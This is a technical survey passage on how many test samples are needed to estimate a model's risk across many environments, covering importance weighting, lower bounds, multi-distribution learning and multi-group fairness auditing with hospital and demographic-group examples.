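At β = 0.1, the best sampling distribution takes 53% of its cases from the blocks, although each hospital has only 10% of its patients there. Sampling a random patient at a random hospital is the right way to estimate the average-case risk, but it takes only 10% of cases from the blocks. Each block then contributes too few cases, which triples the mean square ratio.

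The last column comes from a simpler method than the median of means. The evaluator knows which patients belong to the core, so the evaluator can test the core and each block separately and combine the results as (1 − β) · core risk + β · block risk. Hoeffding's inequality for weighted sums then gives a total of (1 + V) · ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²) tests, up to rounding. This is 1 + V times the 1,659 tests that the flat protocol requires at every hospital. At β = 0.1, the evaluator needs 2,790 tests in the core and 32 in each block.

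Each block needs so few tests because a ten-point error in its risk changes the hospital's risk by only one point. The block estimate can therefore have ten times as much error, so it needs only a hundredth as many tests.

Overlap reduces the number of samples each new hospital adds, but the total still grows in proportion to m as long as every hospital has enough patients of its own. At β = 0.1, a family of 10,000 hospitals has a 1 + V of 119, and for very large families 1 + V is close to β²m.

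The general protocol saves much less in this example. With the batch sizes above and β = 0.1, it needs about 150,000 tests, compared with 165,900 for the flat protocol. For 100 hospitals, it needs fewer tests than the flat protocol only if 1 + V is below about 4. An evaluator who knows that the density ratios are bounded can use fewer tests by applying *Bernstein's inequality*, which uses both the variance and the largest possible value. No ratio exceeds 19 here, so a plain weighted average needs about 26,000 tests.

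### Can another method avoid the χ²-radius?

The number of tests the protocol needs is proportional to 1 + V. Theorem 3.5 of Wu and colleagues shows that, under a condition on the density ratios, no protocol that draws every test case independently from one distribution q can replace 1 + V with something smaller. Let S be the largest mean square density ratio under q, over all environments. Any such protocol needs on the order of S/ε² tests, and S is at least 1 + V for any q.

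The proof constructs two models that are hard to tell apart. Let hospital 7 be the one with the largest mean square ratio, S, and let w(z) be its density ratio for case z. Model A errs on case z with probability ½ + ε·w(z)/S, and model B with probability ½ − ε·w(z)/S. The average of w over hospital 7's own patients is S, so the risk there is ½ + ε for A and ½ − ε for B. An evaluator who can estimate hospital 7's risk with error below ε can therefore tell the models apart.

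The models differ most on the cases with the highest density ratios. Those cases count heavily toward hospital 7's risk but rarely appear in samples from q, so the KL divergence per test is only about 8ε²/S, compared with 8ε² when the evaluator samples hospital 7 directly.

In the core-and-block family with β = 0.5, model A errs on 50.9% of core patients, 59.1% of hospital 7's own block and 50% of everyone else. The divergence per test is about 0.00067. By the sequential inequality of the previous section, the evaluator needs about 4,000 tests to tell A from B, compared with the 50,200 that the table gives as sufficient. (The constants in the published proof are much looser and would give only 47.)

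The argument must change when an evaluator chooses each test based on earlier results, because the choices may differ between model A and model B. Wu and colleagues therefore compare both models with a third one that errs on exactly half of all cases, so its results give the evaluator no reason to favor one kind of case over another. The evaluator's average query distribution under this third model replaces q. If A and B are each hard to tell from the third model, they are also hard to tell from each other. The lower bound is again on the order of S/ε², with a constant half as large.

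### The condition on density ratios

Both versions require every density ratio to be at most c·S/ε, where c is a constant no greater than 1/8. Otherwise, model A's error probability on some cases could exceed 1, and the construction would fail. For any fixed family with bounded ratios, the condition holds once ε is small enough. In the example with 100 hospitals, it holds for ε up to 0.069 at β = 0.5, but only up to 0.024 at β = 0.1.

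Wu and colleagues give an example of why a condition like this seems necessary. Suppose an environment agrees with q except on a rare region, which has probability η in the environment and η³ under q. At ε = 0.05 they allow η = 0.005, so the density ratio in the region is 40,000 and the χ² divergence is about 200. But the region contains only 0.5% of the environment's cases, so even if the model failed on all of them, the risk would rise by half a percentage point, a tenth of the allowed error. An evaluator can therefore ignore the region, although judging by the divergence, it would seem to make testing require 200 times as many samples.

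The example concerns one particular q, and a better q might include the region more often. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the lower bound holds for V itself without the condition, and expect that answering this will take fundamentally new techniques. The core-and-block family shows that, at a fixed accuracy, the bound does not hold for V without the condition.

With a million hospitals and β = 0.01, 1 + V is about 121. The evaluator can test only core patients, estimate their risk to within four points and report that estimate for every hospital. Ignoring the blocks adds an error of at most one point. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,153 tests are enough however many hospitals the evaluator adds, but V grows without limit as hospitals are added. So no lower bound proportional to V/ε² can hold for every family.

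The problem is that V includes small differences that the evaluator can ignore at accuracy ε. Wu and colleagues suggest that a "truncated" χ²-radius might close the gap between the upper and lower bounds. This measure would presumably leave out a small share of each environment before comparing it with q.

### The worst case alone

Theorem 3.5 covers the full risk profile. An evaluator who wants only the worst-case risk has to tell models apart by their largest risk, so the proof carries over only if A and B also differ in that risk. Wu and colleagues do not check that A and B do so when environments overlap, but it follows from their construction.

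Model B's error probability is at most ½ on every case, so its worst-case risk is at most ½. Model A's risk is ½ + ε at hospital 7. At any other hospital j, its risk is ½ plus ε/S times the average of hospital 7's density ratio over hospital j's patients. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most the square root of the product of the two hospitals' mean square ratios, and this square root is at most S. Model A's worst-case risk is therefore exactly ½ + ε.

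The two worst cases are at least ε apart, but the argument requires a gap of more than 2ε, which we can get by slightly more than doubling both models' biases. This roughly quadruples the divergence per test, so the lower bound falls to about a quarter, and the condition on the density ratios becomes about twice as strict. At β = 0.5, the evaluator still needs a little under 1,000 tests. Estimating the worst case therefore takes at least on the order of S/ε² tests, as estimating the profile does, and the numbers of tests needed for the two differ by at most a logarithmic factor when the evaluator samples from the best q.

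For the full profile, the logarithm of m is unavoidable even when V is small. Proposition 3.7 proves this with a family in which each hospital treats exactly half of a set of patient types, and any two hospitals share about half their types. Sampling all types equally gives density ratios of 0 and 2, so V is at most 1. Each hospital j is paired with one model, which errs slightly more than half the time on the types that hospital treats and slightly less than half the time on the rest. The model's risk is ½ + ε/2 at hospital j and within ε/8 of ½ at every other hospital.

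An accurate enough profile therefore reveals which of the m models the evaluator is testing. Identifying one of m possibilities takes about log m units of information. Each test provides at most about (4/3)ε² units, because its result is a nearly fair coin flip. So the evaluator needs on the order of log(m)/ε² tests, and choosing them adaptively doesn't help.

This argument doesn't apply to the worst-case risk, because it is the same for all m models. An evaluator can report ½ + ε/2 for every model and be right without running any tests. The previous section solved a similar problem by adding a base model, but adding one that errs exactly half the time on every type doesn't work here. The evaluator can pick a single type and test it repeatedly. Every alternative is biased on that type in one direction or the other, so on the order of 1/ε² tests are enough to tell the base model from all of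 them. Settling whether a family with small V can force a factor of log m for the worst case alone needs a different proof.

### Infinitely many environments

The factor log m makes the bound useless for an infinite family, even if V is small. But many of the environments may be almost identical. If two distributions have a total variation distance of at most ε/2, the risks of any model under them differ by at most ε/2, because the loss is between 0 and 1. The evaluator can therefore choose a finite set of representative environments, called a *cover*, such that every environment in the family is within ε/2 of a representative.

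In Theorem 3.8, Wu and colleagues apply the earlier protocol to the cover, with accuracy ε/2, and use each representative's estimate for all the environments near it. This takes on the order of (1 + V)·log(N/δ)/ε² samples, where N is the number of representatives and V is their χ²-radius. In the example with a million hospitals, the core alone is a cover, so N = 1 and V = 0.

An older paper on learning agents, *Bounds on sample size for policy evaluation in Markov environments*, also combines importance weighting with covers. It uses the size of a cover to evaluate every decision rule in an infinite class at once.

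Wu and colleagues illustrate their theorem with test cases that consist of k yes-or-no features, such as the answers on a patient questionnaire. In environment θ, each answer is "yes" with probability θ, independently of the others, and θ can be any number from 0 to 1. The model may behave in any way at all on the 2ᵏ possible questionnaires. The number of tests is nevertheless only on the order of

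√k · log( k/(εδ) ) / ε²

The total variation distance between two environments is at most k times the difference in their θ, so a grid of θ values spaced ε/(2k) apart is a cover. For k = 100 and ε = 0.05, the grid has 4,001 representatives, and testing each one separately would take a very large number of samples. But the Shtarkov sum is only about 13, so 1 + V is at most about 13.

Neighboring environments produce many of the same questionnaires. At θ = 0.5, a questionnaire with 100 questions usually has between 40 and 60 "yes" answers, and such questionnaires are also common at θ = 0.52. With k questions, the number of "yes" answers can range from 0 to k, but in any one environment it varies only by an amount on the order of √k, so only about √k environments are clearly different from each other.

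### Importance weighting in machine learning

Machine learning researchers knew about the mean square density ratio long before it was used for capability evaluation. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) studies how to train on data from one distribution Q and perform well on another distribution P. It shows that the variance of the density ratio is exactly χ²(P‖Q), which it expresses through the closely related Rényi divergence. Its error bound for a single fixed model with bounded ratios comes from Bernstein's inequality, which was also used to calculate the 26,000 tests above.

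They also prove that the plain weighted average can be this noisy. Suppose a model errs on every case, so its risk is 1 under any distribution. The weighted average of its losses is then the average of the density ratios, which has variance χ²(P‖Q)/n. Dividing by the sum of the ratios instead of n removes the error in this example. But when the ratios are very uneven, the largest one can dominate the sum, so the estimate depends mostly on a single case.

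Importance weighting can fail suddenly as Q becomes narrower than P. If both are normal distributions, for example, the mean square ratio is finite only if Q's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times P's. Cortes and colleagues trained a classifier on weighted data from mixtures of such distributions. The classifier learned quickly when Q's standard deviation was 0.75 times P's, but at 0.3 times, its error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training examples.

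*Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) adds that whenever P is the wider of the two curves, the density ratio has a heavy tail and its higher moments are infinite. Bernstein's inequality then doesn't apply, even when the variance is finite. The median of means still works in that case because it needs only a finite variance.

### Agnostic federated learning

*Federated learning* trains one model on data from many clients, such as phones or hospitals, without collecting the data in one place. Some clients contribute far more data than others, so a model trained on all the data may do badly on clients with little data. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, train the model to do well on the worst mixture of the clients' distributions. If every mixture is allowed, the risk on the worst mixture equals the worst-case risk over clients, because no mixture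 can have a higher risk than its worst member.

Their guarantee depends on a *skewness* term. Write λᵢ for client i's weight in the mixture and nᵢ for its share of the data. As *Federated Offline Policy Learning* (2023) derives in a few lines, the skewness of a mixture is

Σ λᵢ²/nᵢ = 1 + χ²(λ‖n)

The skewness has the same form as the mean square density ratio, but it compares the weights of clients rather than the probabilities of test cases, so it treats clients as if they had no test cases in common. If 100 hospitals contribute equal amounts of data and all the weight is on one of them, the skewness is 100. At β = 0.1, the corresponding figure is 10.9 for an evaluator who reweights individual patients from the same data, and 3.6 for one who can also choose the sampling distribution.

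The skewness also describes how many samples are needed with pool access. It is 1,000 when all the weight is on a hospital that supplies one case in a thousand. Restricting the possible mixtures reduces the number of samples needed. If no hospital's weight can be more than three times its share of the data, the skewness is at most 3 for any number of hospitals.

### Evaluating several policies from shared data

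In *reinforcement learning*, an agent moves through a series of states, choosing an action in each one and collecting rewards. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the actions, and evaluating it means estimating its expected total reward. Each policy leads the agent to some combinations of state and action more often than others, so it defines a distribution over these combinations, much as a hospital defines one over patients. The unknown reward corresponds to the model's loss, so evaluating K policies at once is close to estimating the risk profile of K environments.

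Chen, Pacchiano and Paschalidis (2024), in *Multiple-policy Evaluation via Density Estimation*, choose one sampling distribution for each step of the process to minimize the largest mean square density ratio over all K policies. This quantity is 1 + V. Their sample complexity is on the order of 1/ε² times the fourth power of the number of steps times the sum of these values over the steps, up to logarithms and smaller terms.

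Unlike the evaluator of Wu and colleagues, they don't know the distributions in advance, so their algorithm, CAESAR, first runs the agent to estimate how often each policy reaches each combination. Estimates within 25% of the true values are accurate enough for choosing the sampling distribution, and they require on the order of 1/ε runs instead of 1/ε². To save samples, CAESAR ignores combinations that the policies rarely reach, much like ignoring the small hospital blocks. This adds at most ε/2 to the error. CAESAR then uses new samples to estimate the density ratios more precisely and computes the K values from them, with a median of means to make the result reliable.

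The best sampling distribution may be one that no policy can produce, because an agent can reach a state only by passing through others. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the choice to mixtures of policies. This problem does not arise with hospitals if the evaluator has input access.

*Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition on the similarity of K policies under which the number of samples needed to evaluate them does not grow with K. But sharing samples doesn't reduce every kind of work. *Explore Once, Evaluate Many* (2026), which studies a simpler setting with one decision per round, separately counts the situations drawn, the queries to each policy and the rewards observed. All the policies can share the same situations, but the evaluator must still query each policy in every situation. Likewise, an evaluator who uses the same 5,990 patients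 to test a model for 100 hospitals may need up to 599,000 density ratios. These take little computation if there is a formula for them.

### Knowing the density ratios

There is usually no such formula for real hospitals, and Wu and colleagues leave the case where evaluators don't fully know the environments to future work. Cortes and colleagues also assume the ratios are known, but note that in practice people usually have to estimate them from data.

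Errors in the ratios cause a bias that more testing can't remove. Suppose the evaluator believes that 40% of hospital P's patients are children, but 50% are. If the model errs on 30% of children and 2% of adults, P's true risk is 16%, but the estimate converges to 13.2%. In general, the bias can be as large as the total variation distance between the assumed distribution and the true one. The evaluator can reduce this bias by collecting more data on the hospitals' patients, which doesn't require running the model.

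Estimating the ratios is feasible when the environments differ in a few recorded characteristics, such as age group, but much harder for whole images. If P and Q differed in ten independent features, each by as much as they differ in their share of children, the mean square ratio for estimating P's risk from Q's patients would rise from 2.78 to about 27,000. Sampling equally from both hospitals keeps the mean square ratio at 2 or below, but a value of 2 is no better than testing the hospitals separately. Environments that differ slightly in many ways can therefore need almost as many samples as environments with no inputs in common.

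The evaluator can sometimes increase the overlap. If two hospitals' X-rays differ only in the hospital name printed in the corner, cropping out the name makes the two distributions identical. The hospitals must then crop it in everyday use too, or the tests will evaluate a different system from the one the doctors use.

The ratios are known exactly when the evaluator constructs the environments. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 prompt templates for a language model and defines each environment as a different mix of them. The evaluator can estimate the risk for each template with 1,337 tests at ε = δ = 0.05. If all 20 estimates are within five percentage points of the truth, so is the estimate for every possible mix. A total of 26,740 tests is therefore enough to estimate the risk in infinitely many environments. The worst environment is always one that uses a single template.

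## Choosing a model for its worst environment

So far the model has been fixed. A developer with many candidate models must instead find the one with the lowest worst-case risk. In *multi-distribution learning*, a learner draws samples from m environments and must find a model whose worst-case risk is at most ε above the lowest that any model in a given class achieves. A sample is now a patient with a recorded diagnosis, and the learner can use the same patient to score every candidate. The guarantee covers only the m hospitals that supply patients.

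Blum, Haghtalab, Procaccia and Qiao introduced the problem in 2017 as *collaborative learning*, in which several parties with different data train models together. Agnostic federated learning has the same goal but works with data collected in advance.

(The hospital figures are again calculations for the example.)

### Two candidates

Suppose a learner has to choose between two models for 100 hospitals. Model A answers by flipping a fair coin, so its risk is 50% everywhere. Model B's risk is just under 45% at every hospital except possibly one, where it would be just over 55%. B's worst-case risk is more than five points higher than A's if there is such a hospital, and more than five points lower if there isn't.

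With ε = 0.05, only one choice is acceptable in each case, so a correct choice reveals whether B has a bad hospital. Determining this is the evaluation problem for environments with nothing in common, which takes about 13,200 samples at δ = 0.05.

The learner can make the problem easier by randomizing. Using A for a random half of the patients and B for the rest requires no samples and gives a worst-case risk within about 2.5 points of the best in both cases. This stops working if B's risk is just under 40% at every hospital except possibly one, where it is just over 60%. The learner then needs about 3,300 samples, a quarter as many but still on the order of m/ε².

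### A sum instead of a product

With more candidates, the learner also has to find out which models are good. The simplest way is to draw enough patients at each hospital to score all N candidates there. By the union bound over models, this takes on the order of log(N)/ε² patients per hospital, or m times as many in total.

For an infinite class, the *VC dimension* d replaces log N. It is the size of the largest set of patients for which the class contains a model for every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. Rules that answer "yes" when one measurement exceeds a threshold have VC dimension 1, and linear rules based on ten measurements have VC dimension 11.

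The simplest plan therefore costs about dm/ε², but the best possible rate is

(d + m) / ε²

up to logarithms. The learning term, d/ε², is the cost of finding a good model for a single environment. The testing term, m/ε², is the cost of checking every environment. With d = 1,000 and m = 100, d + m is 1,100, while dm is 100,000. Apart from logarithms, learning for 100 hospitals then takes only 10% more samples than learning for one.

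To reach this rate, a learner has to choose which hospitals to sample in response to earlier results, which is called *on-demand sampling*. Drawing the same number of patients from every hospital, fixed in advance, can't reach it, because learning from data collected beforehand requires on the order of dm/ε² samples, as Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) note in *Open Problem*.

### The sampling game

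Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, treat the problem as a game. A learner chooses models to make the risk small, and an adversary chooses hospitals to make it large. Both use *Hedge*, a method that keeps a weight for each option and multiplies it by an exponential factor after each result. For N models, the game runs as follows:

1. Give all models equal weight and all hospitals equal weight.
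2. Draw one patient from each hospital and keep these m patients for the next m rounds.
3. In each round, pick a hospital at random according to the hospital weights and draw a new patient from it. Lower the weight of every model that errs on this patient.
4. In the same round, run the current mixture of models on the m stored patients. Raise each hospital's weight according to the mixture's error on its patient.
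5. After m rounds, return to step 2. When the game ends, average the model weights over all rounds, and use these averages to pick a model at random for each future patient.

Sampling thus shifts toward the hospitals where the current models do badly. Hedge guarantees each player an average result close to that of the best single option in hindsight. If the final mixture did badly at hospital 7, the adversary would have done much better by choosing hospital 7 in every round, which the guarantee rules out.

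The number of samples is a sum because the two players need different data. The learner needs estimates of how every model does on the current mix of hospitals. One patient gives an estimate for all the models, but the learner needs a new patient once the hospital weights change. The adversary needs estimates of how the current models do at every hospital. This takes m patients, one from each hospital, but they don't depend on the weights, so the adversary can reuse them for m rounds. Each player therefore uses an average of about one new patient per round, and the number of rounds is on the order of (log N + m·log(m/δ))/ε². Haghtalab and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of samples that matches this order up to the logarithm multiplying m.

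The guarantee applies to the random mixture, not to each model in it. Suppose model A has a risk of 40% at hospital 1 and 0% at hospital 2, model B has the reverse, and model C has 20% at both. Mixing A and B equally gives an expected risk of 20% at each hospital, the same as C. But a developer who draws one model from the mixture and installs it at both hospitals gets a worst-case risk of 40%. The conference version of the paper claims a bound on the drawn model's worst-case risk, averaged over draws, but this example shows that such a bound does not follow from the game. Later papers bound the expected risk at each hospital instead.

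A weighted majority vote removes the randomness but has a weaker guarantee. When the vote is wrong about a patient, models with at least half the weight are wrong, so the vote's risk is at most twice the mixture's. If the best worst-case risk is 4%, the vote's worst-case risk is at most 8% plus ε.

Haghtalab and colleagues also tested the idea on neural networks, simulating on-demand sampling by resampling fixed datasets. They compared it with *group DRO*, which draws equally from all groups and gives more weight to the losses of groups on which the model does badly. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, accuracy in the worst group was 88.9% with resampling and 41.7% with group DRO under standard settings. The gap was much smaller with strong regularization, which limits how closely a network fits its training data: resampling reached 88.8% and group DRO 86.7%. On the language dataset MultiNLI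 with early stopping, group DRO was far better, with 77.7% against 43.1% for resampling.

### The open problem of 2023

The game keeps a weight for every model, so for an infinite class it first needs a finite set of representative models. Haghtalab and colleagues could build this set from about d/ε samples per hospital, which brought the total to (d + m)/ε² + dm/ε. Awasthi and colleagues asked whether the dm/ε term is necessary. They had another method that avoided it but needed d/ε⁴ + m/ε² samples. For d = 1,000, m = 100 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, the hoped-for rate of (d + m)/ε² gives 440,000 samples, compared with 2.44 million for the first method and 160 million for the second.

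Proofs about such games usually bound each player's losses separately, whatever the other player does. Awasthi and colleagues showed that this approach can't work here, because for some sequences of hospitals fixed in advance, a learner needs on the order of dm/ε² samples to perform well. A proof of a better bound must therefore use the fact that the adversary follows a particular method.

*Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) gives such a proof, with a bound of (d + m)/ε² samples up to logarithmic factors. The learner keeps all its samples in a growing pool and in each round picks the model with the lowest weighted error on the pool. The number of patients in the pool from each hospital is proportional to the highest weight that hospital has had so far. If every hospital in turn held nearly all the weight, the pool would have to be about m times larger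 than the bound allows.

Hedge changes the weights too slowly for this to happen. Raising a hospital's weight from below 1/8 to 1/4 takes at least on the order of 1/ε² rounds, and at most eight hospitals can have a weight of 1/8 or more at once. The game lasts only about log(m)/ε² rounds, so only about log m hospitals can ever reach 1/4. For smaller weights, Zhang and colleagues group hospitals whose weights rise at the same time. They conclude that the highest weights each of the m hospitals ever reaches add up to at most a power of a logarithm.

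Peng independently proved nearly the same bound in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023), with an extra factor that grows more slowly than any power of m/ε.

These results establish how the number of samples needed grows, but the published algorithm is far from practical. With the constants of Zhang and colleagues, it would need a pool of more than 300 trillion patients for d = 1,000, m = 100 and ε = δ = 0.05.

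The low rate also depends on randomization. Zhang and colleagues prove that for some classes, outputting a single model from the class requires on the order of dm/ε² samples, even with on-demand sampling.

On-demand sampling can be slow if the learner has to wait for each result before requesting the next patient. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) shows that the learner can still come close to the best rate by requesting patients in about √m batches, where m is the number of hospitals. For 100 hospitals, that is ten batches, ignoring logarithmic factors.

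### When one model is perfect everywhere

If some model in the class makes no errors at any hospital, the cost falls to (d + m)/ε, as Blum and colleagues proved in 2017. Their method works in rounds:

1. Draw patients from an equal mixture of the remaining hospitals and learn a model with a low average risk on them.
2. Test the model at each remaining hospital.
3. Assign the model to the hospitals where it passes, and repeat with the others.

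At most half the hospitals can have a risk of twice the average or more, so at least half pass in each round. With a hundred hospitals, this takes at most seven rounds. Testing takes few samples because a good model makes almost no errors. Ruling out a risk above 5% takes 59 tests without an error, and halving the limit only doubles that number.

### When the recorded diagnoses are noisy

Real records contain mistakes, so even the best model will seem to make errors. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, ask whether the 1/ε rate still holds with such mistakes. They assume *bounded noise*, meaning that one rule in the class is the best possible at every hospital and that, for each kind of patient, the recorded diagnosis differs from that rule's prediction with probability at most η < 1/2. The learner can give each hospital its own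 model.

For a single hospital, the fast rate still holds. Learning takes about d/(ε(1 − 2η)) samples, so 25% noise only doubles the number needed. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that about (d + m)/ε samples, the natural extension of this rate to m hospitals, are not enough in general.

The difficulty is in the testing step. With 25% noise, the best rule has an observed error rate of 25%, and a model five percentage points worse has an observed error rate of 30%. Telling the two apart takes at least about 430 patients instead of 59, by the sequential inequality. Halving ε raises this to about 1,660, so the number of patients needed again grows as 1/ε².

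A learner that knows the best rule needs fewer patients. A model whose risk is five points too high must disagree with that rule on 10% of patients, because on those patients the model errs 75% of the time and the rule errs 25% of the time. Scoring both on the same patients cancels the noise wherever they agree, so about 1/ε patients are enough. But the learner has to learn the rule first, which takes about d/ε patients. Certifying that a model is near-optimal at one hospital therefore takes the smaller of 1/ε² and d/ε patients, up to logarithms.

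Hanashiro and colleagues prove that no test does better. In their hard example for small d, most patients are of one common type and the rest are spread over d² rare types. The best rule either answers "healthy" for every type or answers "ill" for d of the rare types, chosen at random. A model that always answers "healthy" is optimal in the first case, but its risk is ε above the optimum in the second. With far fewer than d/ε patients, the learner sees too few of each rare type to identify those d types, and the rise in the overall error rate is too small to detect.

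With m hospitals that have no patient types in common, the affected types may be at any one of them, so the learner has to test each hospital separately. Learning can't avoid this cost. A successful learner ends up with a near-optimal model for every hospital, and can use it as the reference in the cheap comparison above. Learning must therefore cost nearly as much as testing, and at constant noise the lower bound is

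d/ε + m · min(1/ε², d/ε)

When d is larger than 1/ε, the testing term is m/ε², the same as with no limit on the noise. When d is smaller, the bound is dm/ε, and the learner does no better than it would by learning each hospital separately. The formal theorem requires both d and 1/ε to be at least 40 million, so it describes how the number of samples grows but doesn't give a usable figure at ε = 0.05.

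Their algorithm chooses between two strategies. Joint learning follows the rounds of Blum and colleagues with a noise-tolerant test, while separate learning ignores what the hospitals share. With the same noise limit everywhere, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the costs are

- joint: d/(ε(1 − 2η)) + m(ε + η)/ε²
- separate: dm/(ε(1 − 2η))

For 100 hospitals and η = 25%, this gives:

| VC dimension d | Accuracy ε | Joint | Separate |
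|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 12,400 | 40,000 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 1,024,000 | 400,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 1,420,000 | 40,000,000 |

In the second row, testing accounts for 1,020,000 of the joint strategy's 1,024,000 samples. Learning a simple rule from scratch at every hospital takes fewer samples than testing a shared one.

By the formulas above, joint learning needs fewer samples at ε = 0.05 once d is above 3. But its published bound also contains the square of log(m/δ), which is about 58 here at δ = 0.05. With all the published logarithms included, joint learning needs fewer samples only when d is above about 130.

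These sample sizes assume that the learner only has to get within ε of a known noise limit. If each hospital has its own lowest possible risk, getting within ε of the highest of these takes about as many samples, even if the learner has to estimate that figure. A stricter goal is to get within ε of the lowest possible risk at every hospital, when the noise varies and the learner doesn't know it. An error rate of 30% could then mean a poor model or poor records. To tell which, the learner has to see several patients of the same type, and Hanashiro and colleagues prove that this adds at least m√d/ε samples. They don't know whether the true number is as high as dm/ε.

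They also leave open how many samples it takes to find one shared model under bounded noise. The number can't be lower than the bound at constant noise, because a learner with a good shared model could assign it to every hospital.

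## Auditing many demographic groups

Auditors check a model for discrimination by comparing how well it works for different groups. The model is again fixed, and each demographic group is an environment. The number of groups grows faster than the number of hospitals because each combination of attributes defines a group. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as being female or being over 60, define 1,024 groups, and twenty define more than a million.

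*Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) studies an auditor who looks for groups with a large *gap*, the absolute difference between the model's risk in that group and its average risk over all groups. The loss is 0 or 1 and can record any yes-or-no outcome, such as a wrong diagnosis or a refused loan.

The auditor only has to decide whether the largest gap is zero or at least ε, not estimate its size. The guarantee doesn't cover models whose largest gap is between zero and ε.

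(The figures for the 1,024 groups are calculations for the example unless the text names a source.)

### Testing for the largest gap

Even this easier task takes on the order of m/ε² tests when the auditor draws people at random from a population with m equally common groups. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 1 by comparing two models. Model A errs on half the people in every group. Model B does the same except in one group, where its risk is higher by slightly more than ε, because that group also raises the average it is compared with.

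Only one draw in m comes from the bad group, and all other draws look the same under both models. The proof measures the difference between the two distributions of a draw by the squared *Hellinger distance*:

H²(P, Q) = Σ ( √P(z) − √Q(z) )²

Here the squared Hellinger distance H² between A and B is at most 4ε²/m for one draw. The quantity 1 − H²/2 multiplies over independent draws, so after n draws it is at least (1 − 2ε²/m)ⁿ. The total variation distance is never larger than H, so it stays small, and the auditor can't reliably tell A from B, until n reaches the order of m/ε².

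For 1,024 groups, a ten-point gap (ε = 0.1) and a 5% failure probability (δ = 0.05), this inequality requires about 26,600 draws. The sequential inequality used for the hospitals gives a stronger bound of about 133,000 draws.

This proof works even if the auditor knows which group is under suspicion, because the auditor still needs many random draws to find enough members of that group. An auditor who can choose which groups to sample avoids this problem but doesn't know which group to check, and the earlier argument with one base model and m alternatives again gives m/ε². According to Monteiro Paes and colleagues, Kearns and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that on the order of m/ε² random draws are enough.

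### From the worst group to the worst quarter

Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore replace the largest gap with the CVaR of the gaps, which is the average gap over the worst-treated share a of the groups. They write the CVaR level as α = 1 − a. With 1,024 equally weighted groups and a = 0.25, the CVaR is the average of the 256 largest gaps. The CVaR never exceeds the largest gap, and with m equally weighted groups it equals the largest gap at a = 1/m.

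A large CVaR implies a lower bound on the variance of the risks across groups, and the variance is much easier to estimate. If the CVaR is at least ε, the worst share a of the groups has an average gap of at least ε, so its average squared gap is at least ε². The variance over all groups is then at least aε², even if no other group has a gap. If all the gaps are zero, the variance is zero.

The auditor can therefore estimate the variance and report a violation if the estimate is at least aε²/2. For example, when ε = 0.1 and a = 0.25, the auditor has to distinguish a variance of 0 from one of at least 0.0025, and the cutoff is 0.00125.

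### Why two people per group are enough

The variance of the group risks is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. The average risk is easy to estimate. To estimate a squared risk, the auditor tests two people from the same group and multiplies their losses. The product is 1 only if the model is wrong about both people, which happens with probability equal to the squared risk.

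One person is not enough to estimate a group's squared risk. A loss of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the average squared loss is the risk itself.

Suppose a model never errs in half the groups and errs on 20% of people in the other half, so its average risk is 10%. If an auditor picks two people at random from the whole population, the model errs on both about 1% of the time, compared with 2% if both come from the same randomly chosen group. The difference, 0.01, is the variance of risk across groups. Its square root is 0.1, which matches the ten-point gap between each group's risk and the average.

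A single pair reveals almost nothing about its own group. But the average over many pairs reveals how much the groups differ, without an accurate estimate for any of them. If the auditor happens to have M people from a group and the model errs on X of them, the estimator uses every pair at once through the ratio

X(X − 1) / ( M(M − 1) )

It also divides by the probability of having at least two people from the group, to make up for groups that supply fewer.

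Even a small number of random draws often includes two people from the same group, just as two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. With n draws from m equally common groups, about n²/(2m) pairs fall in the same group. In the example, 512 draws average only half a person per group but give about 128 such pairs. The noise in an average over N pairs falls as 1/√N and must be smaller than aε², so the auditor needs on the order of 1/(a²ε⁴) pairs, which takes on the order of √m/(aε²) draws.

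The published bound for equal weights adds a term for estimating the average risk:

√m/(aε²) + 1/(a²ε⁴)

### Groups of unequal weight

The auditor may weight groups by their share of the population or in some other way, and may sample some groups more often than others. For the pair term, the best choice is to sample each group in proportion to its weight raised to the power 2/3. The factor √m then becomes √K, where K is an effective number of groups:

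log₂ K = 3 · log₂ Σ w^(2/3)

The sum is over the group weights w. The right-hand side is the *Rényi entropy of order 2/3*, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread. K equals m when all weights are equal and is smaller otherwise.

Suppose each of the ten attributes applies to 20% of people, independently of the rest, and the auditor weights groups by population share. K is then about 261 instead of 1,024, which halves the pair term. The largest group, people with none of the attributes, is 10.7% of the population but receives 3.5% of the draws. The rarest group receives 33 times its share. The theorem also requires that no group's weight exceeds a.

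For equal weights, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that an auditor who draws people at random can't avoid the factor √m in the number of samples. In their construction, a share a of the groups has a gap, and a fair coin flip for each of these groups decides whether its risk is above or below one half. Averaged over the coin flips, the first person drawn from such a group is as likely to suffer an error as under a fair model. The auditor therefore gets evidence of a gap only after drawing a second person from the same group.

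The resulting lower bound is on the order of (1 − a)²·√m/(√a·ε²). It depends on m and ε in the same way as the pair term, but it depends on a differently. It has no term corresponding to 1/(a²ε⁴).

### Choosing the groups

An auditor who can choose the groups can pick them at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and test two people from each instead of waiting for pairs to appear. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that this takes on the order of 1/(a²ε⁴) tests, however many groups there are.

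The number of samples needed can be independent of the number of groups, m, because a fixed share a of the groups is equally easy to find at any m. If a quarter of the groups have a gap, eleven randomly chosen groups will include at least one with a gap about 96% of the time, whether there are a thousand groups or a million.

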